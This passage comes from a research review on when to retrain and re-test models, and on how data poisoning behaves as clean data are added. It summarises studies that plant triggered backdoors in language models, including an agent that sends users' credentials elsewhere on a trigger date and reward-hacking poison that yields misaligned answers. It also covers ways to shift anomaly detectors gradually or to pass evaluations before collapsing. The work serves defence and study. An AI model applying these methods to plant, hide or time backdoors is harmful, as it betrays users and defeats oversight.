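| Wildlife photographs | 3.050 | 3.737 (ADWIN) | 2.497 |
| Synthetic, moving inputs | 0.3829 | 0.3841 (CARA) | 0.3724 |
| Synthetic, moving class boundary | 0.0668 | 0.0726 (CARA) | 0.0627 |

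UPF had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets. It reduced the cost by 18% on the wildlife photographs, 8% on the data with a moving boundary and 5% on electricity prices, but by less than 0.5% on the other three. CARA did slightly better on the seventh, flight delays. The forecasts could still be improved. When the retraining cost was set low (*α* = 0.1), UPF retrained 2.5 times on average on the electricity data and reached 75% accuracy, while the oracle retrained 5.6 times and reached 83%.

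The same paper gives a quick check on whether to retrain at all. Over *T* steps, the best schedule contains at most *T* − √(*α* / *L*) retrainings, where *L* is the largest difference in error between two consecutive models on the same data. With eight steps, *α* = 0.36 and *L* = 0.01, the maximum is two retrainings. But the bound is loose. On one synthetic dataset, it ruled out retraining only when *α* was above 0.96, although the oracle stopped retraining at about 0.5.

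### Fixed dates and adaptive rules

Papers from 2026 differ on whether adaptive rules are better than retraining on a fixed schedule. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) argues that calendar retraining is "rarely a decision rule", because it can come too early or too late. It proposes comparing the deployed model with a shadow version that has kept learning, and retraining when the difference is large enough to justify the cost.

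In an experiment with 3,933 runs, Dasari found that retraining on fixed dates usually gave higher accuracy than adaptive rules, which retrain in response to the data. He gave each rule the same maximum number of retrainings and measured accuracy after the data had drifted. On synthetic data with a sudden change, fixed dates gave 70.3% accuracy, retraining when the error rate passed a limit gave 61.8%, and retraining when the drift detector ADWIN signalled a change gave 61.4%. Under gradual drift, fixed dates were ahead by 9.8 and 16.0 percentage points. The error-limit rule often used up its retrainings on random fluctuations before the drift began. The adaptive rules did better only when the data alternated between two patterns, and that difference could have been chance.

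Part of the calendar's advantage came from retraining more often, since ADWIN used only 30% of its allowance under gradual drift. The test therefore does not show that fixed dates are better timed. *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (2026) compared a monitoring rule with a calendar that acted equally often. The rule searched for a new form of forecasting model 8.99 times per series and the calendar 9.00 times, with no statistically distinguishable difference in accuracy. The monitoring signal restarted at its highest level after each change, so three errors in the same direction were enough to trigger it again, and in practice the rule acted at nearly regular intervals.

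*Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* reports the opposite result when correct answers arrive late. Its contextual bandit, a method that learns which action to take in which conditions, did better than a fixed schedule with the same number of retrainings. Dasari assumed in his experiment that correct answers arrive immediately, and he expected delays to make adaptive rules worse. The evidence is inconclusive, but a fixed schedule is a reasonable starting point for a team without a well-tested alternative.

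The dates need not be evenly spaced. *The Challenger* (2025) compares even spacing with geometric spacing, where each gap is a fixed multiple of the last. If a store grows to 64,000 records, retraining on the whole store after every 1,000 records takes 64 runs over about 2.1 million records in total, while retraining at 1,000 records and then at each doubling takes seven runs over 127,000. But the later gaps are long, so the team reacts more slowly. Geometric spacing makes sense if each new record matters less as the store grows, which is plausible for clean data from an unchanging source but not when the data drift.

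### How quickly deployed models have declined

A measured decline in performance can suggest a retraining interval without a full cost calculation. In *MANTIS*, Deniz, Nabeel and colleagues (2025) describe a system that detects malicious web domains soon after they are set up. They trained it on one week of data and tested it on unseen domains from the days that followed, repeating this at the start of three different months. On average, its precision (the fraction of flagged domains that were malicious) stayed within 3% even after three weeks, but the decline became noticeable after 14 days. They retrain every day because they have the resources to, and advise anyone who doesn't to retrain at least every two weeks.

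This advice is based on precision, which doesn't reflect the malicious domains that the system misses. Some of the decline may also be deliberate. Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues (2024), in *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions*, note that malware authors can often test their files against current detectors and change them until they pass. Malware authors do this to avoid detection, not to corrupt the training data, but the drift they cause depends on which detector is in use. A retrained model could therefore decline at a different rate from its predecessor.

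Rates of decline also vary widely between tasks. Bošanský and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a simple spam filter's accuracy fell from 97% to 75% over four years, or about half a percentage point a month. A team that used the two-week period from MANTIS for such a filter would probably retrain it far more often than necessary.

### Using retraining research to schedule tests

CARA, UPF, Dasari's experiment and the advice from MANTIS concern when to retrain, while the inspection formula and the work of Zhang and Esposito concern when to test. The difference matters because CARA, UPF and the rules in Dasari's experiment use labelled data that arrive free at every step. A team scheduling evaluations has to decide how often to pay for such data, which these methods don't address. Retraining can also correct drift that nobody has noticed, whereas an evaluation helps only if it changes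 what the team does next.

Measured rates of decline are still useful for scheduling tests. UPF requires records of how past models performed on later data. If the future resembles the past, a team can use the same records to estimate the fastest decline to expect and how long it can safely wait before the next test.

The best period also depends on what the team can do about a bad result. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) assigns separate costs to retraining, alerting staff and rolling back to an earlier model, and notes that other recent methods consider only retraining. A rollback could end the harm within hours, while retraining could take days and could reproduce the fault if the bad records are still in the store.

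### When the costs are guesses

Teams rarely know *c*, *λ* or *h*. The evaluation cost is the easiest to find, but the fault rate and the daily harm may be little better than guesses. Because the formula takes a square root, an error of a factor of four in one of the three makes *T*\* wrong by only a factor of two. The table uses the earlier example, where the true values give 20 days.

| Error in the estimates | Calculated period | True cost per day |
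|---|---|---|
| None | 20 days | $50 |
| *c* four times too high, or *λ* or *h* four times too low | 40 days | $62.50 |
| *c* four times too low, or *λ* or *h* four times too high | 10 days | $62.50 |
| *c* four times too low, and both *λ* and *h* four times too high | 2.5 days | About $203 |

One fourfold error raises the cost by only 25%, but three that push in the same direction quadruple it. Regol and colleagues found similar tolerance in UPF, though they published this test for only one dataset, the game critiques. There, *α* had to be far from its true value before the cost rose by more than 1%, and overestimating it did more damage than underestimating it.

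*λ* is especially uncertain when faults are rare. If a team has found two faults in 800 days, its estimate is 0.0025 a day, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0003 to 0.009, which gives periods from 57 days down to 11. A team that has found none in that time should not set *λ* to zero, because the period would then be infinite and it would never test. It can instead use the 95% upper limit, about 3 / 800 per day, which gives a period of 16 days. Both calculations count only faults that the team's tests can find. OpenAI's tests before the April 2025 update did not measure sycophancy, so their results could not have been used to estimate how often it arose.

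The values also change over time. Zara's weekly interviews nearly doubled between March and September 2026. If harm grows in proportion to use, doubling the use of a system shortens a 20-day period to about 14 days.

The fault rate may rise for a while after a known event, such as a product launch or a change in prices. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) notes that teams often choose their retraining thresholds out of habit, and recommends retraining when the probability that the data have shifted exceeds the cost of an unnecessary retraining divided by the cost of missing a real shift. The same reasoning applies to an extra evaluation. If the next evaluation is 20 days away, finding a fault today would prevent $20,000 of harm in the example, so an extra $500 evaluation is worthwhile once the probability of a fault exceeds 2.5%. A new data supplier could easily raise the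 probability above that level.

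## How does a poison's effect change as clean data are added?

Adding clean data can weaken a poison, strengthen it or leave it unchanged. The effect seems to depend mainly on whether the planted behaviour has a trigger and whether the store already holds clean records that closely resemble the poisoned ones.

### Dilution, fixed totals and later clean training

Researchers test the effect of clean data in three ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose again that a store holds *k* poisoned and *n* clean examples.

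In a dilution experiment, *k* stays the same and *n* grows, so the poison share falls. Training usually takes more steps because there are more examples. A team that retrains from scratch on its whole store faces the same situation if the store keeps growing after an attacker stops adding to it.

In a fixed-total experiment, *k* + *n* stays the same, so every extra poisoned example replaces a clean one. The count and share of poisoned examples rise together, so the experiment alone cannot show which of them matters. Similarly, in a store that keeps only its latest 30,000 records, the count and share rise together as a batch of poisoned records enters and fall together as it drops out.

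In a later-training experiment, the model trains first on the poisoned data and then on clean data alone. A team that fine-tunes each model on only the newest records is in the same situation.

### Poison count and poison share

The best evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. As is usual, they trained the larger models on more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They counted an attack as successful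 if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by more than 50.

With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poison made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents.

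Larger models may need fewer examples to learn something, which could have offset the dilution and produced this result. To check, the researchers also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. The backdoor was about as strong either way, so dilution had little effect even when model size stayed the same.

Souly and colleagues then resumed training a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a different backdoor, which made it switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate depended mostly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and with a lower share the model just took longer to see them. Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch, the group of examples used in one training step, made each one less effective. The researchers suggest that the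 model needs a certain number of training steps that include some poison to learn the backdoor.

The number of poisoned examples also determined how often the attack succeeded when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Adding more harmless instructions to the training data made little difference to the success rate.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on conversations in which an AI agent ran software commands. In the poisoned copies, the stated date fell in 2026 and the agent also ran a command that sent the user's credentials elsewhere. Across 161 runs, they separately varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of benign examples from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if the model ran the extra command on at least 90% of test requests with the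 trigger date.

The backdoor was never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, and it was common from about 1,000. The poisoned share of the data was a poorer guide. Installation rose from none of 18 runs at the lowest shares to all four at the highest, but it dipped from 22 of 48 runs with a share between 25% and 35% to 6 of 17 with a share between 35% and 45%. Pallakonda and colleagues go too far in saying that grouping the runs by share gives "no steady trend at all", because this was the only dip and it rests on 17 runs. But runs with a high share also tended to have a high number of poisoned examples, so some rise would appear even if share did not matter. The minimum of 750 is better evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

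The backdoor's strength also varied by chance. Four runs used the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples and differed only in their random seed. Two ended with attack success rates above 99%, one with 89% and one with 23%, though their training losses were almost identical. A team that retrained twice on an unchanged store could therefore get a reliable backdoor in one version and a weak one in the next, with almost no difference in training loss.

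In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that, for a behaviour with no trigger, the share of poisoned examples in the training data mattered more than their number. They told a "teacher" model to love a particular subject, such as Catholicism, and to keep its answers short. The teacher then answered ordinary questions, and the researchers removed any answer in which their filters found a reference to the subject. "Student" models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the subject. The researchers measured this by asking a student 50 questions of the form "Name your favourite ..." and counting how often it named the subject.

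When the researchers mixed clean answers into the training data of a Gemma-3 student, 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Poisoned examples made up 40% of the data both times. This test covered one subject and one student, and the researchers say that computing costs limited their statistical testing. The wording of the questions also mattered a great deal, in a way that neither the number nor the share of poisoned examples would have predicted. Training on 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended questions led the student to name the subject more than 50% of the time, while 5,000 answers to moderately open-ended questions kept it below 20%.

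### Clean data that strengthen a poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data could create a backdoor. Until then, the debate had been over whether clean data weakened a backdoor or made no difference. Their main experiment used subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. They told Qwen3-8B to answer everything in German and asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only answers that were plain lists of numbers, so no training example contained a German word. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these examples and asked it ten everyday questions, five times each. They repeated the questions with Michael's name, with other names and with no name.

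After training on the poisoned examples alone, the model never answered in German. The researchers then added clean lists, which the original model had written for users with other names or no name. As they added more, the model answered Michael in German more often, reaching 72.0% of responses with 100,000 clean examples, when the poison share was down to 4.8%. The model still never answered in German when the prompt contained another name or none. With Gemma-3-4b-it and 15,000 poisoned examples, the rate of German answers to Michael rose from 0% to 98.7%.

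They also ran an experiment that kept the total at 30,000 examples and varied the share that was poisoned. Qwen3-8B never answered in German when none of the data was poisoned. The rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% was poisoned, and returned to zero when all of it was. The rate also rose and then fell in a second set of runs, but it was 36.7% when 30% was poisoned and peaked at 46.0% when 35% was, so the position and height of the peak are uncertain.

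A larger dataset also means more training steps, which might have brought out the trait on their own. To test this, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the same 5,000 poisoned examples for 8,210 steps, as many as the largest mixture needed. The model still never answered in German. They used this control only for the two ends of the dilution curve, so part of the rise between those ends could be due to longer training.

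Two of their other experiments avoid the problem because every run took the same number of steps. In the first, they trained a small image classifier on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on test pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the share rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead gave a share of 6.2%, so a larger dataset alone did not cause the rise.

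The second experiment tested harmful behaviour while keeping the total number of training examples fixed. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the way a task was scored, under a system prompt that told it to care only about passing. Clarke and colleagues then asked Qwen3-8B unrelated questions under the same prompt. Without this training, 4.3% of its answers were misaligned (harmful or hostile), compared with 6.7% when all 970 training examples were poisoned and 15.7% when 20% were. The effect was much smaller than in the German experiment, and the researchers reported each run at its worst point during training, which raises the figures slightly.

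The researchers also found the effect without subliminal learning, by training models on 600 examples that answered requests from Michael with archaic bird names. Adding 20,000 examples with bird names still in use raised the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that seemed to come from the 19th century from 8.1% to 71.9%. An AI model scored the answers leniently. When the researchers checked 220 of the positive answers from Gemma-3-4b-it by hand, they found a coherent 19th-century persona in only 55.5%. The measured percentages are therefore probably too high, although the archaic language appeared only when the prompt named Michael.

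The poison's effect depended on the clean data resembling the poisoned data. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers removed the effect. In one setting, replacing half of them reduced the rate from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers. The total amount of new data is therefore a poor measure of how much a poison's effect might change, because records of the same type as the poison could matter far more than a larger number of unrelated ones.

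### How more clean data can produce a stronger backdoor

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect by noting that every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (Michael's name), so the data don't show which of them goes with German. They suggest that training favours the task because it is much more prominent than a single name. The model answers the everyday questions in English because they don't involve lists of numbers. The clean examples contain the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation for the German.

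They turn this idea into a ridge regression, a statistical method that fits weights to data while keeping the weights small. In the notation used above, it gives

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c* / *k* + *c* / (*a* + *qn*)).

*L* is the fraction of the planted trait that the model links to the trigger. *q* measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same kind of prompt without the trigger). The constants *a* and *c* describe how hard it is for the model to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and *a* is much smaller than *c*.

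Clarke and colleagues chose *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and *q* = 1, *L* is 0.03 without clean data, 0.37 with 1,000 clean examples, 0.69 with 10,000 and 0.76 with 100,000. As matching clean examples increase, *L* approaches an upper limit of 1 / (1 + *c* / *k*), which is about 0.77 here and depends only on the poison count. The formula is therefore consistent with both clean data strengthening a poison and the count rule that Souly and colleagues found. Which one an experiment shows would depend on how much matching clean data it starts with.

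Measurements inside the models support the explanation. When Clarke and colleagues told the original model to answer in German, its internal state shifted by 736. They then measured how far two fine-tuned models had moved in the same direction. A model trained on 100,000 poisoned examples alone had moved by 100 on prompts with Michael's name and 51 on prompts with other names. A model trained on 5,000 of those examples and 100,000 clean ones had moved by 600 with Michael's name and about 30 with other names. They compared only one model of each kind.

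The formula fits the results only roughly. For *q* = 1, it predicts that the trait peaks at a poison share of 50% when the total number of examples is fixed, but the measured peaks were at 30% and 35%. It also predicts that increasing both poisoned and clean examples strengthens the trait. In an experiment with a misaligned teacher, however, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 70% with 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean examples to 26% with 150,000 of each. Clarke and colleagues call the model a simplified hypothesis.

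### Too much poison or too little

Two of their results without clean data differ widely, but they come from different models. Qwen3-8B produced German in at most 4.0% of responses as the poison increased from 5,000 to 100,000 examples, whereas Gemma-3-4b-it reached 74.0% in a run with 100,000 poisoned examples.

Gemma-3-4b-it could learn the backdoor from poison alone, given enough of it. At the end of training, it answered Michael in German 0% of the time with 15,000 poisoned examples, between 10% and 30% with 50,000, between 54% and 84% with 100,000, and 100% with 200,000. It needed clean data to learn the backdoor only when the poison count was between a few thousand and about 50,000. For Qwen3-8B, that range was from about 500 to more than 100,000. The researchers also used different training settings for the two models, so the difference may not be due entirely to the models. The formula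 predicts that poison alone has almost no effect in any quantity, so it does not explain these results.

With very little poison, adding clean data could also weaken the backdoor. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 500 poisoned examples and different numbers of clean ones, with two runs each. The highest rates of German in the two runs were:

- 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean examples;
- 16% and 16% with 50,000;
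- 0% and 6% with 100,000;
- 0% and 2% with 200,000.

Even 5,000 poisoned examples had no effect on their own, so 500 presumably have none either. As clean data were added to a store containing those 500, the poison could then go from having no visible effect to a moderate one and back to none. Among the four studies, this is the clearest case of a non-monotonic effect when the poison stays the same. But the evidence is weak, because another set of three runs with 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples reached an average of 21.3%.

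The researchers link the decline to the number of poisoned examples per batch, since the rate fell as the average dropped below one. This can't be the whole explanation, because with 1,500 poisoned and 400,000 clean examples, a batch held only 0.48 poisoned examples on average, yet each run's highest rate was still between 42% and 62%.

### Clean data that hide a backdoor

Clean data can also remove a planted behaviour from ordinary inputs while leaving it in place for inputs with the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues measured how often their agents ran the malicious command when the date was not the trigger. Of the 36 installed backdoors trained with at least as many benign as poisoned examples, 31 led the agent to run the command on no more than 2% of these requests. Where poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 backdoors had a rate that low. The median rate fell from 94%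 with 795 benign examples to 13% with 1,591 and 0.3% with 3,181.

Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern with risky financial advice. After training on 1,500 such examples without a trigger, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 19% to 25% of the time. Adding 30,000 clean examples reduced this to between 3.4% and 6.4%, close to the original model's 4.8%. When the poisoned examples had a trigger and were mixed with the same amount of clean data, the model gave misaligned answers 3.3% to 5.4% of the time without the trigger and 49% to 54% with it.

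A team that does not know the trigger would get almost the same result from both models trained with clean data. It might conclude that the clean data had repaired both models, when it had repaired only one. A falling rate of bad answers on ordinary tests is therefore weak evidence that a poison has lost its effect.

### Clean training after the poison

Training on clean data after the poisoned data can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues took models with a backdoor that almost always made them switch to German and trained them on clean text alone for at least another 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had arranged the poisoned examples among the clean ones in the earlier training. With one arrangement, the rate dropped faster at first than with another, so the backdoor looked weaker in an early test, but the rate was higher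 after 3,000 steps. The team tried only three arrangements and drew no general rule from them.

A backdoor can also fade while the poison is still in the training data. Clarke and colleagues usually fine-tuned only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. When they adjusted all the weights of Gemma-3-4b-it, the model learned to answer Michael in German, but in six of nine runs it later stopped completely. This didn't happen in any of the nine adapter runs on the same data. The two sets of runs used different learning rates, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

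None of the four studies tested whether later clean training can create a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues mixed poisoned and clean examples from the start. A team that fine-tunes on one month's records at a time might train on the poison in March, see no effect, and train on matching clean records in April. The model might then learn to link the trait to the trigger, or forget what it learned in March. Published results on mixed data do not show which is more likely.

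### The four studies side by side

The table compares what the researchers planted, what they varied and what clean data did.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Models | What the researchers varied | Effect of clean data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish, German or harmful compliance after a trigger | 600 million to 13 billion parameters; pretraining and fine-tuning | Poison count, amount of clean data, later clean training | Little when mixed in; slow weakening afterwards | Only three tests of later training |
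| Pallakonda and colleagues | Malicious command on a trigger date | Qwen3-4B; fine-tuning | Poisoned and benign counts separately | No clear effect on installation; hid the backdoor on ordinary requests | No run without benign data; training steps not matched |
| Draganov and colleagues | Favouring a subject, with no trigger | Gemma-3 in the test of share; fine-tuning | Count and share | Weakened the trait as the share fell | One subject and one student in that test |
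| Clarke and colleagues | Several traits, usually tied to a name | Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-4b-it and a small image classifier; mainly fine-tuning | Clean data with the poison fixed; share with the total fixed | Strengthened the trait within limits | Control for extra steps only at the ends of the main curve |

### Why the results differ

Triggers explain most of the disagreement over whether a poison's effect depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data. Without a trigger, poisoned and clean examples teach the model conflicting behaviours on the same kinds of input, so the ratio between them should matter. If the poison uses a trigger, the model can learn both behaviours and produce the poisoned one only when the trigger is present.

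In Clarke and colleagues' runs with Gemma-3-4b-it, the same 2.5% share of poisoned examples had very different effects on a triggered behaviour. With 750 poisoned examples out of 30,000, the model never answered in German, but with 2,500 out of 100,000, it did so up to 92% of the time in the one run they tried. However, the larger dataset also gave the model more training steps. In their experiments on financial advice, clean data removed untriggered misalignment but left triggered misalignment in place. They also cite work by Schrodi and others on subliminal learning, in which taking 25% of the data from an unbiased teacher almost eliminated the trait.

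Rando and Tramèr, cited by Clarke and colleagues, offer one possible counterexample. They poisoned human feedback data to plant a backdoor with a trigger, and failed when the poison share was below about 5%. The backdoor may have needed a minimum share of poison or a minimum number of poisoned examples. The percentage alone doesn't show which, because in a dataset of fixed size a minimum share is also a minimum count.

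A more direct test would use the triggered version of Draganov and colleagues' attack, in which hints of Ronald Reagan in the prompt made the model favour Catholicism. They trained the model on 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples and did not vary the mixture. If the trigger explanation is right, doubling only the clean examples should have little effect on this version but a clear effect on the original attack.

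The disagreement over whether adding clean data strengthens a triggered backdoor probably comes from the amount of clean data the experiments started with. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, every poisoned example had a clean counterpart in which the model refused a harmful request that lacked the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues always used at least 795 benign examples, which came from the same pool of conversations as the poisoned ones but had an earlier date and lacked the malicious command. By Clarke and colleagues' formula, matching clean data had already produced much of their effect at both teams' starting points. Neither team's results therefore rule out strengthening at lower levels of clean data.

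Souly and colleagues found that clean data had little effect during the poisoning and that the poison's effect declined slowly with clean data afterwards. The order of training accounts for these two results. It does not explain why Draganov's team found that the poisoned share of the data mattered while Pallakonda's team found that the number of poisoned examples did, because both teams mixed their clean and poisoned data. The difference between pretraining and fine-tuning does not explain it either, because both teams fine-tuned their models and Souly's team found that the number mattered at both stages.

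Model size is also an unlikely explanation. The count rule held for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and Draganov and colleagues' main Gemma-3 student, with 12 billion, is within that range. Size can still affect how strong a poison is. When Draganov and colleagues poisoned Gemma-3 models of three sizes to express admiration for 30 public figures, the poison worked for more of the figures in the largest model than in the smaller ones.

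Part of the difference may come from the measurements. Pallakonda and colleagues classified each run as installed or not installed, using a 90% success rate as the cutoff, which could hide a gradual effect of the poison's share of the data below that cutoff. Draganov and colleagues reported the success rate itself, so a gradual effect was easier to see.

### How common the effect might be in real stores

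None of the four teams studied a real data store or estimated how often a poison's effect rises and falls in one. They made the poison themselves and usually knew the trigger, and they tested the effect of clean data mostly on open models with at most 13 billion parameters. Each point on their dilution curves comes from separate training runs. The poison's effect in a model retrained from scratch would follow such a curve only loosely, because each new version varies randomly.

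For clean data to strengthen a poison's effect, the poisoned records must share a feature, the store must contain clean records of the same kind without that feature, and the number of poisoned records must fall within a certain range. These conditions are plausible. For example, records from one supplier could all carry the same template or tag, while similar records from other suppliers do not. Clarke and colleagues describe a related risk for a company that trains one model on the outputs of several specialised models. If one of the specialised models has an unwanted trait, its subject area could act as the trigger. They suggest removing or standardising marks that identify a source before mixing data from different sources, but have not tested whether this works.

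Clarke and colleagues warn about auditing data in isolation, because a set of examples that is harmless on its own may have an effect in a mixture. Suppose a team checks a new supplier by training a trial model on that supplier's records alone. In the German experiment, this check would have found nothing, however long the trial model trained. Training the model on the new records together with similar existing ones would be more likely to reveal the trait, provided the team's tests happened to include the trigger. The result would still apply only to the mixture tested, which later additions would change and deletions could change too. Clarke and colleagues do not discuss how often to re-evaluate a model as its store grows.

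## Can a poisoned model pass several evaluations before it misbehaves?

A poisoned model can pass several evaluations before it misbehaves, at least in experiments. An attacker can spread poison over many updates so that no single update changes the model enough to make it fail a test. Poison can also have no effect until a certain batch of data arrives or someone deletes other records from the data store. The mixture experiments kept the poison the same and varied only the clean data, but in the attacks below, the attacker also chooses the timing.

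### Moving a detector a little at a time

The early research concerns anomaly detectors, programs that learn what normal activity looks like and raise an alarm when something differs too much from it. Normal activity changes, so operators retrain these detectors on recent data. An attacker who can send traffic through a network can therefore add to the training data without breaking into anything.

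Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, studied a detector that looked for unusual traffic in backbone networks, which carry internet traffic over long distances. The detector used principal component analysis to find how traffic on different links usually rises and falls together. The attacker sent extra traffic while the detector was learning, so that the detector would later mistake an attack for normal variation.

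On clean data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. In the group's early tests, adding an average of 10% to the traffic on the poisoned links raised the miss rate to 24%. In a slower method, called Boiling Frog, the attacker increased the traffic by 5% each week and had a 50% chance of escaping detection after three weeks. Weekly retraining helped the attacker because each new model learned from traffic that already contained some poison. A team that compared each week's model only with the previous week's would have seen a series of small changes. The attacker needed to send traffic across the network, and did better with some knowledge of the traffic already on it. These results come from experiments rather than from attacks discovered by an operator.

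Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tried gradual poisoning on neural networks that monitor industrial equipment, and found it much harder. Their detector was an autoencoder, a network that compresses the sensor readings, tries to reconstruct them, and raises an alarm if the reconstruction differs too much from the readings it received. The attacker controls a sensor and sends increasingly false readings until the detector accepts one that hides real damage, such as a reading that a tank is nearly empty while it overflows.

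Kravchik and Shabtai developed two ways of choosing the false readings, but both could hide only a few types and sizes of attack. On SWaT, a widely used dataset from a water-treatment testbed, neither could hide any of the ten relevant attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai had assumed that the attacker knew the detector's weights and retraining schedule, so this failure is fairly strong evidence that regular retraining does not make every detector easy to poison. But the detector retrained only on data that had raised no alarm, which limited the size of each poisoning step, and a better method of choosing the readings might still succeed.

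### How many records it takes to move an average

We can calculate how far an attacker could move a very simple detector between two evaluations. Suppose the detector stores the average of *n* points, treats a new point as normal if it lies within a distance *r* of that average, and then updates the average with the new point. An attacker who wants the detector to accept some distant point will place every new point as far in that direction as the rule allows.

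If the store keeps every point, the first new point brings the total to *n* + 1 and moves the average by *r* / (*n* + 1). The second moves it by *r* / (*n* + 2), and so on. After *i* points, the total shift is

*r* / (*n* + 1) + *r* / (*n* + 2) + … + *r* / (*n* + *i*) ≈ *r* ln(1 + *i* / *n*).

Each new point moves the average less than the one before, because the store has grown. If the store has a fixed size and each new point replaces one at the average, every new point moves the average by *r* / *n*, and *i* points move it by *ri* / *n* in total.

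The team sets the re-evaluation period by deciding how large a shift it can tolerate and solving for *i*. If that shift is *D* times *r*, the next evaluation is due after *n*(e<sup>*D*</sup> − 1) new points in a growing store and after *nD* in a fixed-size one. The table shows the results for *n* = 1,000.

| Tolerated shift | Growing store | Fixed-size store |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5*r* | 649 new points | 500 new points |
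| *r* | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2*r* | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5*r* | About 147,000 | 5,000 |

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analyse this kind of detector under the same two rules for updating the average. They credit Nelson and Joseph (2006) with showing that the number of points an attacker needs grows exponentially with the shift if the detector keeps all past data. They find that the number grows only linearly if the store has a fixed size. Both results agree with the formulas above. Kloft and Laskov also note that a detector that keeps all past data is slow to adjust to legitimate changes. A team that keeps only recent data to cope with drift therefore makes large shifts easier for an attacker.

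The attacker's progress also depends on which record the store discards. Discarding one at random gives the same shift as before, on average. Many stores instead discard the oldest record, which at first is a clean one from the original position. Each replacement then moves the average by *r* / *n* plus 1 / *n* of the shift so far, and the attacker shifts the average by 0.5*r* after about 406 points instead of 500.

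These figures assume that every new point comes from the attacker. If the attacker supplies only a fraction *ν* of them, the clean points pull the average back, and the shift levels off at *rν* / (1 − *ν*). An attacker with 10% of the new data can therefore move the average by only about 0.11*r*, however long the attack lasts. To reach 0.5*r*, the attacker needs at least a third of the new data. With 40%, this takes about 2,310 new points, clean and poisoned combined, in a fixed-size store of 1,000. Kloft and Laskov also find that limiting the attacker's share of the traffic puts a strict upper bound on what the attacker can achieve.

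Limiting how much any one source can contribute may therefore protect this detector better than testing it more often. The limit fails if one attacker can pose as multiple sources.

Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker can add data but cannot alter existing records, and always knows the detector's current average. They checked their results on real web traffic and recorded attacks. A deep neural network does not store an average, so the numbers in the table can't be used to schedule its evaluations. But an evaluation still has to measure the shift from a trusted starting point, as in the FDA's comparison with the original device.

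### An update that suddenly breaks the model

A careful evaluation can at least detect part of the change caused by gradual poisoning, but *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that barely affects accuracy until the last update. The attacker first feeds the model a long series of slightly altered batches that make it unusually sensitive to one later batch. When the model trains on that batch, its accuracy collapses.

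The largest effect came in a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices calculate changes to a shared model and send them to a central server. Pang and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, until it was 83.38% accurate. After 1,000 poisoned updates, its accuracy was still 82.09%. One more update, calculated from a clean batch, reduced it to 27.66%. Without the 1,000 earlier updates, a single poisoned batch under the same limit on update size reduced accuracy only to 72.07%.

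Screening the final batch would have found nothing wrong. The damage also depended on the number of preparatory updates. In another test, accuracy after training on the clean final batch was 84.12% following 50 preparatory updates and 41.71% following 500.

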